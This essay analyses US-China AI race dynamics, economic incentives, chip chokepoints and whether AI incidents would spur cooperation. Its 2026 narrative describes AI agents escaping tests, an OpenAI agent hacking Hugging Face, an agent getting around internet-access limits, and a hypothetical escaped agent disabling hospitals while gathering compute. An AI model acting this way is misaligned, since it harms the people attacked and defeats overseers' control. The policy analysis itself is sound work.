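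In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries, but the United States moved ahead economically. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine-made, interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, which a broad supply of mechanical engineers made possible. A century later, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it dominated consumer electronics and memory chips. Ding argues that Japan did not because the United States was better at getting computers into the rest of its economy.

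Suppose one country has an AI system that raises a firm's productivity by 30%, and 10% of its economy uses it. Its rival has an older system that raises productivity by 20%, but 40% of its economy uses it. Productivity across the whole economy rises by 3% in the first country and 8% in the second. A government that judged AI by this measure would worry less about being eight months behind and more about training engineers and persuading hospitals to buy software.

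Chinese policy partly fits this description. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus" for using AI across industry, consumption, public services and government. It targets adoption of smart devices and AI agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and it sets no date for AGI. The plan also fits Sullivan's impression of how Chinese officials meant to use AI.

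But China has not given up on the frontier. In October 2025 the Communist Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan called for the full implementation of AI Plus and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in fields such as chips. DeepSeek, one of the country's leading AI companies, openly aims for AGI. China may also emphasize adoption partly because it cannot buy enough of the best chips and so has good reason to make the most of cheaper models. Its priorities might change once it had the chips. Some Chinese technologists reportedly felt despair about Mythos, which suggests that they were not content to come second.

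The United States is more openly committed to a race than China is. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, although the plan also includes measures to speed up adoption. If China prioritized adoption and the United States did not, American leaders might fear Beijing less, or they might see a chance to extend their lead.

Ding's argument depends on AI spreading as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies. Adopting electricity and computers required new factories and people who could program. A sufficiently capable AI might do much of the work of adoption by writing the software, redesigning the workflow and training the staff. If it could also do the research needed to build its successor, a short lead might grow before the rival had time to catch up through better adoption. The historical cases cannot rule this out, because no earlier technology could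 install or improve itself.

The argument also applies more to economic strength than to weapons. A model that finds flaws in power grids is useful to an intelligence agency even if no factory adopts it. Leaders who judge national power by growth over several decades have much more reason to accept Ding's view than those who fear a sudden military disadvantage. China's central government has set targets for adoption, so officials there deal with it as a matter of policy, while in the United States it is mainly up to companies.

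If both governments came to value AI adoption more, a cap on the largest training runs would be much easier for them to accept than a cap on the total number of chips. Companies could go on using and improving their existing models under a cap on training runs. A cap on chips could restrict adoption itself, because a country needs a great many chips to run those models for hundreds of millions of people.

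## Could the same gains strengthen the motive to race?

Companies can sell existing AI models for years without anyone training a larger one, so part of the income from AI does not depend on a race. The rest goes to whoever next has the best model. As that part grows, waiting means giving up more income. A government that distrusts its rival may also see the rival's new income as a threat in itself.

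### A bigger prize for the winner

If AI is worth twice as much as expected and the follower's share stays the same, AI's value passes Tan's race threshold sooner. Tan expects that value to grow faster and faster because AGI could do each extra task at almost no cost.

Earlier deployment also leaves less time for safety research. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect for an investment of 10, if the system's value doubles every year and the risk of disaster starts at 100% and halves with each year of research.

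| Value today | Follower's share | Years until deployment | Risk of disaster at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.5 | 9% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.6 | 17% |
| 4 | 0% | 1.8 | 29% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 3.5 | 9% |

Making the prize four times as large roughly triples the risk. Giving the follower 37.5% of this larger prize cancels the increase in risk, because the race threshold depends on the difference between the leader's income and the follower's.

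The RAND model gives the same answer, because growth that makes both countries richer in proportion can make a race worse. If winning is worth 100 and losing 20, a danger of 30 is enough to make restraint stable. If both values double, the gap between them grows from 80 to 160 and the danger has to exceed 32, so a danger of 30 is no longer enough. If each side instead gains an extra 100 whoever wins, the gap and the threshold stay at their original levels.

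*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a choice between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. It measures the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win, so doubling that value halves the relative harm unless the danger grows too. A mutual pause is stable under more conditions when the winner gains a smaller advantage. A race is most likely to be the only stable outcome when the two countries are almost level.

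Roussel and colleagues are hopeful because people seem to be taking the danger more seriously. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But a moratorium becomes easier only if the perceived danger rises faster than the perceived gains, and investors have been raising their estimates of the gains very quickly.

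### Who gains more?

The analysis so far assumes that each country cares only about its own gains. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states care about who will gain more from cooperation, not whether both will gain, because the one that gains more may use its advantage to harm the other.

Joseph Grieco (1988) turned this into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*. If *G* is what a state gains, *R* is what its rival gains, and *k* is how much the state minds a gap, then the agreement is worth

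*U* = *G* − *k*(*R* − *G*).

Suppose a deal on chips would bring the United States 10 and China 15. If *k* is 1, the deal is still worth 5 to Washington. If *k* is 3, it is worth −5, and Washington refuses even though the deal would make it richer. If the deal were ten times larger, it would be worth −50. With a fixed split, a government that cares this much about relative gains objects more strongly as the gains grow.

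Models of races between companies include a similar term called enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), it measures how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At the maximum of 1, the firm considers them equally bad, so once it is behind it has nothing to lose by cutting corners.

Neither term explains why a state would care so much about the gap. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) offers an explanation. In its model, states want only their own absolute gains, but each can later use force. A relative gain blocks cooperation when it would let the side that gained more benefit from attacking. If war would be too destructive for either side to benefit, the two can cooperate despite the gap.

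In a simplified example, two states each hold half of something worth 100, and an agreement would raise one side's chance of winning a war for all of it from 50% to 60%. Attacking would then be worth 60 to that side, minus the damage it would suffer in the war, while peace is worth 50. The agreement would therefore give that side a reason to attack only if the damage would be less than 10.

A nuclear war would harm either country far more than that. By Powell's condition, relative gains should not prevent the United States and China from cooperating, as long as Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would protect the loser of an AI race. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect AI to let the leader use force without suffering much harm, which would make relative gains an obstacle to cooperation again. Governments also use force and threats short of nuclear war, for example in cyberspace or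 around Taiwan, and a modest advantage could be worth having in those cases.

Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that concern about relative gains weakens quickly as more states take part, because a state that refuses a good deal with one rival falls behind all the others. AI competition is close to the two-country case, where this concern is strongest.

AI income is also unusually easy to turn into military power. To arm itself with tourism income, a country has to tax it, buy weapons and wait for delivery. The operator of a data centre that serves customers could switch it almost at once to searching for flaws in an enemy's software, using the same chips and perhaps the same model. The American company Anthropic built its programming tool, Claude Code, for commercial reasons, and the company's growth depends heavily on it. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic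 said in its prospectus that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating the tool to attack about 30 targets around the world, with a few successes.

### When dependence becomes a weapon

Trade gives each country something to lose from a conflict, but it can also let one country pressure the other by withholding what it needs. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, because users want to join the system that others already use. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut a rival off. In 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks after the European Union ordered it to, which made it very hard for Iran to get paid for its oil.

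The supply chain for AI chips has even fewer hubs than most. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counted one to three companies at many of its steps. The nuclear goods that governments control to prevent proliferation have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted Chinese access to the best AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has persuaded or pressed allies to do the same.

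The case for these controls is a relative-gains argument. A chip sale makes both countries richer, but American officials expect the extra computing power to help China's military and intelligence services, and they consider that harm greater than the lost income. The controls could even support restraint, because American laboratories would have time to test more carefully if their lead grew from eight months to two years.

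But China can do the same to the United States. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in motors, magnets and missiles. When Beijing began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025, some foreign car factories soon had to stop work. A trade truce that October eased some of both countries' controls for a year, as Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported. Each country had shown that it could hurt the other, which helped produce the truce but also led both to look for other suppliers.

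That search has continued. On 15 November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. China is building its own chip industry for the same reason. If both succeed, each will be less able to harm the other economically and will have less to lose by breaking off trade.

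Belfield would use the hubs differently. He proposes letting only countries with certified rules for advanced AI import the best chips, much as countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with nuclear power. China wants the chips, so Washington could offer them in return for limits on development. But it would have to make the offer before China can manage without them, and it would be giving China the computing power it now withholds.

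### What does 1914 show?

The First World War is the standard objection to the idea that trade keeps the peace, because Britain and Germany fought for four years despite being among each other's best customers.

Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu (2012) dispute this in *Trading on Preconceptions*. They point out that the war started between Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which had weaker economic ties, and that the closely connected powers of western Europe had settled several earlier crises without fighting. In their view, alliances drew the trading states into a war that began elsewhere. This is a good argument about the outbreak, but trade did not stop the war from spreading. A war over Taiwan could also begin with a dispute that has little to do with US-China trade.

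German fears about Russia resemble the AI race more closely than British trade does. Russia's economy was growing fast, and French loans had paid for railways that could carry Russian troops west. The Russian army expected to complete a large expansion by 1917, and Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, wanted to fight before then. Russia's growth had become a reason for Germany to attack, because German generals expected Russia to spend the new wealth on its army.

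Economic ties could be used as a weapon in 1914 as well. The historian Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that the British navy planned to use Britain's control of shipping, insurance and finance to wreck the German economy within months. Other historians doubt that the government ever really adopted this plan. If Lambert is right, British officials understood the chokepoint idea a century before Farrell and Newman named it.

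No great power had nuclear weapons in 1914, and several governments expected a short war. Under Powell's condition, Russia's relative gains were therefore far more dangerous to Germany than China's are to the United States today.

### Who would lose from a slowdown?

Economic gains also change politics inside each country, because people who have invested in rapid growth will defend it. The amounts are now very large. In the table, "annualised" revenue means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve.

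| Measure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion, about half of it in the third quarter | Company figures, interim |
| Anthropic operating loss, third quarter | $567 million | Company figure, interim |
| OpenAI revenue, third quarter | About $10 billion | Unnamed source, unaudited |
| OpenAI operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion | Unnamed source, unaudited |
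| OpenAI annualised revenue, end of November | About $50 billion | Press report, unaudited |
| Planned 2026 investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion | Plans after first-quarter results |
| Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power | $800–900 billion | Estimates |

The figure for Anthropic's revenue comes from Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), and the figures for both operating losses come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Interim figures do not normally receive a full audit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently, so the gap between their revenues is uncertain. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported the investment plans, which Amazon and Alphabet have since raised.

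Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, most of which was an accounting loss. The AI blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and had to record the notes as a larger debt as the shares became more valuable.

Anthropic's spending commitments are a more serious reason not to slow down. The company has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is available, which it expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Three months of those payments would equal more than half of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter. Most of its customers pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The company warned investors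 that slower growth could strain its cash and increase the risk of default.

A pause in training would not stop sales, and chips not training a new model can serve customers. But Anthropic signed these contracts expecting rapid growth. At its third-quarter rate, $900 billion is about 13 years of revenue. Thezvi reads the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

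Investment in AI gives other businesses an interest in speed too. Chip makers, builders, power companies and lenders all lose if laboratories need fewer data centres. Some suppliers are also shareholders. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon took part in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares in November, and several of them sell Anthropic the computing power it will buy with the money.

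The stock market gives the public a share in that interest. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares in its initial public offering, which began trading on 19 November. It had set aside up to 20% of them for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). At the end of the first day, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion on a fully diluted basis (The Paypers, 2026, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*). Microsoft and Nvidia were together worth $7.4 trillion (based on figures in Mint, *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*). If news of a slowdown cut those two companies' share prices by a tenth, savers and pension funds would lose $740 billion, and they would probably blame the government that had agreed to the slowdown.

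Investors also have a reason to want some safety. Anthropic told them that a serious incident at any leading laboratory could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A slowdown that applied to every company might raise profits, because training new models is expensive and OpenAI still spends about twice what it earns. Investors therefore have much more reason to oppose a pause by their own company alone than one that also binds its competitors.

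Investors may also slow the industry. The Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* describes growing doubts about whether the industry's spending will pay off soon. If investors cut funding, laboratories would have to train fewer models, even without a treaty. A government that feared losing the race might then pay for the data centres itself.

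### How the two governments justify going ahead

Trump makes an economic case against regulating AI. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States led the world in super intelligence and would not allow "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He credited the boom in AI investment with driving American growth, according to ABC Color's *Trump dice que no va a consentir que la IA se regule* (2026). But he conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

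His administration has also used the race itself as an argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces how American officials came to describe safety rules as threats to the country's technological leadership, and how companies encouraged them. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri calls the resulting belief that a country must give up oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice".

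Abiri thinks sacrificing safety for speed fails even if national security is all that matters. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that makes this trade gains a lead that soon disappears. This argument is persuasive if AI keeps spreading as it has, but it will not convince someone who expects a few months' lead to be decisive. He also claims that good regulation often helps innovation, but notes that much of the research on this concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

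Xi speaks about fair access to AI, and Beijing rarely says outright that it opposes a slowdown. In July he told an AI conference in Shanghai that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He had earlier proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation that would help make the technology a "public good". China offers cheap, openly available models to developing countries, which wins it friends and customers.

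A cap at today's level would conflict with this position because it would leave American companies ahead. China therefore has reason to oppose a limit because it is still behind, and the United States has reason to oppose one because China might catch up. Larger gains strengthen both reasons, since they make the American lead more valuable and increase what China loses by remaining behind.

### What did restraint cost in 2026?

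Some companies did slow down that year. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

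In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering training, testing and any tool use by its most capable models. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks.

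The August pause sacrificed little, since two weeks is about 8% of a six-month lead over China and 4% of a one-year lead. Shelving a finished flagship model was probably a bigger sacrifice. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow between the end of September and the end of November, and that its quarterly performance was almost 20% below its own projections. The missing model may explain part of this, but so may OpenAI's steep price cuts and its competition with Anthropic. OpenAI did still release a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. Investors remained willing to fund the company, which in November was completing a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion.

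These companies had strong reasons to stop whatever their rivals did, because a laboratory that cannot control its agents faces lawsuits, regulators and angry customers. The pauses fit the earlier finding that doubts about one's own system are a reason to wait. They are weaker evidence that a company would give up a safe and profitable model to slow the race.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over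 safety and security concerns.

Six weeks later, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for the share sale. Thezvi thinks the company will accept the evaluators but will not slow down alone. This fits Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026, which dropped an earlier promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton business school said that investors were being asked "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while capability could outpace safety.

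### Can restraint cross a border?

There is no public sign that any Chinese laboratory slowed down in response to this. Part of the reason is that a foreign rival can hardly see a pause in training. Customers notice when a promised model is not released, but OpenAI still has GPT-6.1 Astra and could use it for research or let the government use it.

Roussel and colleagues describe another obstacle, which they call subversion. The leading country pauses because it fears a disaster and is fairly sure of winning, but the country behind keeps going because it sees a small chance to overtake. A pause by one American company is vulnerable in the same way, because its domestic competitors can take its customers.

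Safety methods may spread between the two countries more easily than pauses. A Chinese company that learns how OpenAI's agents escaped has good reason to fix the same fault in its own tests, and it can do so without falling behind its competitors. Restraint that would make a company fall behind would require the American government to bind all its own companies and then show Beijing that it had done so.

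### When do gains calm a race?

The size of the gains matters less than what a country would lose by coming second. If the United States and China both earn most of their AI income from models they already have, and each expects to keep earning it whoever builds the next one, greater wealth is a reason for caution. Jones's model and Ding's history describe this situation. This reasoning also requires that neither country can easily use its extra income against the other.

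The gains of 2026 mostly do not meet these conditions, so for now larger gains probably strengthen the motive to race more than they weaken it. A few American companies receive a large part of the gains and have promised to spend many times their revenue on computing power. Their share prices depend on models that do not exist yet. China gets a share through its own industry, but it cannot count on American chips. Both countries also expect the technology to make their armed forces stronger.

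That could change without a treaty if the income proved durable. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, when the company held back its best model, but did not fall. If a laboratory could keep its customers for a year without releasing a new flagship model, its investors would have much less to fear from a pause. Washington could also more easily offer Beijing a limit on new models, because the American economy would not depend on the next one.

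## Would both governments recognise an AI incident as a reason to cooperate?

An AI incident can bring the United States and China to negotiate only if both governments see it as a shared danger. Either could instead see it as an attack, a chance to embarrass the other, or an accident that needs no diplomacy. People who study AI risk have long disagreed about whether any failure would be clear enough to make even one government act, and the events of 2026 are a first test of their predictions.

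### The dispute over warning shots

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued that AGI would have no fire alarm. He cited a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thought this was because people check how others are reacting before they show alarm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected that people would always be able to dispute signs of dangerous AI, as they can with smoke.

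The essay was about people who work on AI, but two governments that hide their alarm from each other could make the same mistake.

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, saw little reason to expect governments to handle AI better after a warning than they had handled gain-of-function research after COVID-19. The pandemic had killed millions of people, yet governments had not agreed to ban this research, which can make viruses more lethal or more contagious. Few people had a stake in it, and much of its funding was public. AI has far more money behind it, and its dangers are harder to explain.

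In May 2025 Trump did order a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous research of this kind. But the order came more than five years after the pandemic began, and it was an American decision that singled out research in China, not an international ban.

Several people replied that Soares was drawing too much from one case. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed out that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. Another reply listed successes, including the work to fix the Year 2000 computer bug, the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. These examples give mixed support to the idea that an AI incident would lead to cooperation. The reaction to the 2001 attacks was strong, but it included two wars. Under Nunn-Lugar, former enemies worked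 together to control a dangerous technology, but only once the Soviet Union was collapsing.

Another reply cited researcher Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. This supports Soares's argument, since both governments want AI very much.

Other respondents put more hope in AI companies than in governments. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot at less than 10%, but gave an 80% chance that, if one happened, people would put more resources into safety and be more careful about building stronger models.

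The record of 2026 supports this last group best. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work after their agents broke into other organisations. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a timeline by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that considers loss of control the world's most pressing problem, reports that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the tools for slowing AI development a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. In 2022, a reply to Soares linked to a prediction market that gave only a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That estimate now looks much too low.

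As Soares predicted, governments have not imposed limits so far, but American politicians have responded. Members of both parties wrote letters to OpenAI, a Republican senator opened an investigation, and Senator Bernie Sanders and a House Democrat announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. The reactions that 80,000 Hours lists up to mid-September were all about regulating American companies, and none included a proposal to negotiate with China.

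As Yudkowsky predicted, people disagreed about what the Hugging Face hack meant. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, said in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that the attack should be "a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously". A week later, Klonick (2026) replied in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that the real lesson was how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington at the time to press for the quick release of the company's latest model, which was involved in the attack.

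A bigger incident might leave less to argue about. But *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that even a large and fairly unambiguous warning could prompt little reaction, or one that backfires.

### What people notice and whom they blame

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an analysis from the summer of 2026, lists eight conditions for a warning shot to work. It must be likely and come early enough to act on. People must feel its effects, suddenly and unexpectedly. They must believe that AI caused it, and it must turn them against further AI development. A suitable policy must also be available. The analysis concludes that there may well be no incident that meets all eight.

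Severity matters less if few people see the harm. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved.

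It can also be very hard to establish that AI was the cause. If a terrorist used an AI model to design a virus, doctors would probably find nothing in the virus to show it. The model's developer might have the conversations, unless the terrorist had split the work between several accounts and models. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and when the analysis appeared, investigators had not confirmed whether AI was involved. Breaches leave better evidence. When hackers used AI agents against nine Mexican government agencies, the hackers' code changed so quickly that it revealed the use of agents.

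Even when everyone agrees that AI was involved in an incident, they may respond by wanting more AI. After Chinese hackers misused Anthropic's programming tool in 2025, the company argued that the same abilities made the tool crucial for defence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that a rival's attack on critical infrastructure would probably come during a wider crisis, when the public would blame the rival and pay little attention to the technology.

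The United States and China could interpret the Hugging Face attack very differently, and not necessarily as a reason to cooperate. The company first tried to analyse the intrusion with American models, but their safety rules blocked the attack code it submitted because they did not distinguish defenders from attackers. It then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, takes this as a sign of how much countries need each other when AI fails. Z.ai used it to argue that China's open models are safer, according to Prof G Media's *Is China Winning the Global AI Trust War?*. An American official could equally conclude that the United States needs better defensive models of its own.

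### One accident with the details changed

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills, and the agent escapes and shuts down the computers of eleven hospitals in Ohio. Surgeons postpone operations and ambulances drive further, but nobody dies. The agent also disables a hospital in Chengdu. Within a day the company reports the escape and hands over its records, which show that the agent was collecting spare computing power.

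American leaders would be angry, but they would have good reason to talk because both countries have victims, the cause is clear, and the Chinese engineers probably know how to stop the agent. The table changes one feature of this case at a time.

| Feature | Original case | Changed to | Likely reaction in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Nobody dies | Sixty patients die | Far more attention, and demands to punish somebody |
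| Visibility | Patients find hospitals closed | Hospitals report a routine software fault | No public pressure, though officials might settle it quietly |
| Certainty about AI | Records show the agent acting alone | The records are missing | Suspicion of human hackers |
| Misuse | The agent escaped from a test | A criminal gang stole and used it | A request for arrests, then talks if Beijing helps |
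| Attack | The agent escaped from a test | A Chinese intelligence officer directed it | Retaliation |
| Whose model | Chinese | American, rented by the Chinese company | Some of the blame moves to the American developer |
| Who was hurt | Patients in both countries | Only Americans, near a naval base | Suspicion that somebody chose the targets |

The last change is especially dangerous because the accident itself could be identical. An agent looking for poorly protected computers might reach hospitals near a naval base by chance, but an American analyst would see a target that a Chinese planner might choose before a war over Taiwan.

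How much such evidence changes an official's mind depends on what the official already believed. In an example with invented numbers, one American official thinks, before seeing any details, that there is a 30% chance that an incident like this is a deliberate attack, and another thinks 80%. The example also assumes that the damage in Chengdu is ten times as likely after an accident as after an attack, and that the absence of Chinese victims, together with the naval base, is three times as likely after an attack as after an accident.

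| Evidence | Official who began at 30% | Official who began at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital in Chengdu also failed | 4% | 29% |
| Only hospitals near a US naval base failed | 56% | 92% |

If wrongly retaliating would be twice as bad as wrongly holding back, an official should retaliate only when the chance of an attack is above two thirds. Neither official would retaliate in the original case. If the failures were limited to hospitals near the base, only the distrustful official would. Good evidence can therefore prevent retaliation even between governments that distrust each other, but when the evidence is ambiguous, the outcome depends on how much they distrusted each other beforehand.

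If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital network, Beijing would have reason to believe it was an accident, because American agents escaped from tests several times in 2026. It would also have reason to suspect a cover story, because a government that wanted to attack the network could do so and then blame a runaway agent.

### Do American and Chinese officials fear the same thing?

Experts in the two countries seem to agree more than their governments do. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing reports from unofficial dialogues that many experts on both sides have similar concerns, including loss of control over AI and its use in cyberattacks and biology. People who attend such meetings are probably more worried and more cooperative than their colleagues, and Xiao was arguing for more talks shortly before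 Trump's visit to Beijing.

Some independent evidence suggests that China's concerns about AI are changing. Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety there, found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI grew by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Earlier Chinese rules focused on political control of AI systems' output, and concern has since moved towards what agents can do. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column that cites Concordia's figures.

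The Chinese delegates at Geneva in 2024 treated runaway AI as an academic worry. In July 2026 Xi told the AI conference in Shanghai that countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control" and set up early warning and emergency response. Human control could mean preventing a system from escaping its operators, or it could mean keeping AI under state control, which fits the older Chinese rules. An escaped agent that damaged hospitals would be a loss of control in both senses. A chatbot that spread forbidden political ideas would be one only in the second sense, but Beijing might want to report that through an incident channel as well.

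American policy also leaves unclear how officials would treat an AI accident. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, which Xiao describes as placing the subject firmly within national security. They cover cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use. Officials who work from these documents have categories for hostile acts, and may put an accident into one of them.

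Beijing mainly suspects that safety talks are a way to hold China back. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned before the September dialogue that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Xi made a similar point in Shanghai when he opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Thorbecke explains that Chinese officials fear Washington could use AI safety to justify blacklists and export controls, as it had already done with national security. The fear is reasonable, since American officials do want to preserve their lead. Washington suspects the opposite, and Trump has said that warnings about AI help China.

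These suspicions would affect any proposal made after an accident. If a Chinese AI agent disabled American hospitals and Washington then asked to inspect Chinese laboratories, Beijing would see the demand it already expected. It might accept the same inspections more easily after an American agent had damaged Chinese hospitals, because American laboratories would then be inspected first.

Each side already treats faults in the other's technology as possibly deliberate. Xiao recounts that a Chinese government database of software flaws listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. The United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on security grounds. Xiao warns that governments with little time and little trust might mistake a technical failure for hostile intent.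 The hospital example suggests Xiao is right, though trust would matter less if Beijing could quickly produce convincing records.

### What did players do in RAND's crisis exercises?

RAND has used role-playing exercises to study how American officials might react to such a crisis. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, ten to sixteen players spend two hours as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the players recommend what the president should do. RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios when Rich Girven of RAND described the project.

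The scenario closest to the hospital case is "Robot Insurgency", in which AI agents attack the United States. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs held over two months from spring 2025. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread worldwide and are taking over factories.

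| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

In every run, the players first tried to work out who was behind the attack, and especially whether China was involved. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI agent had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

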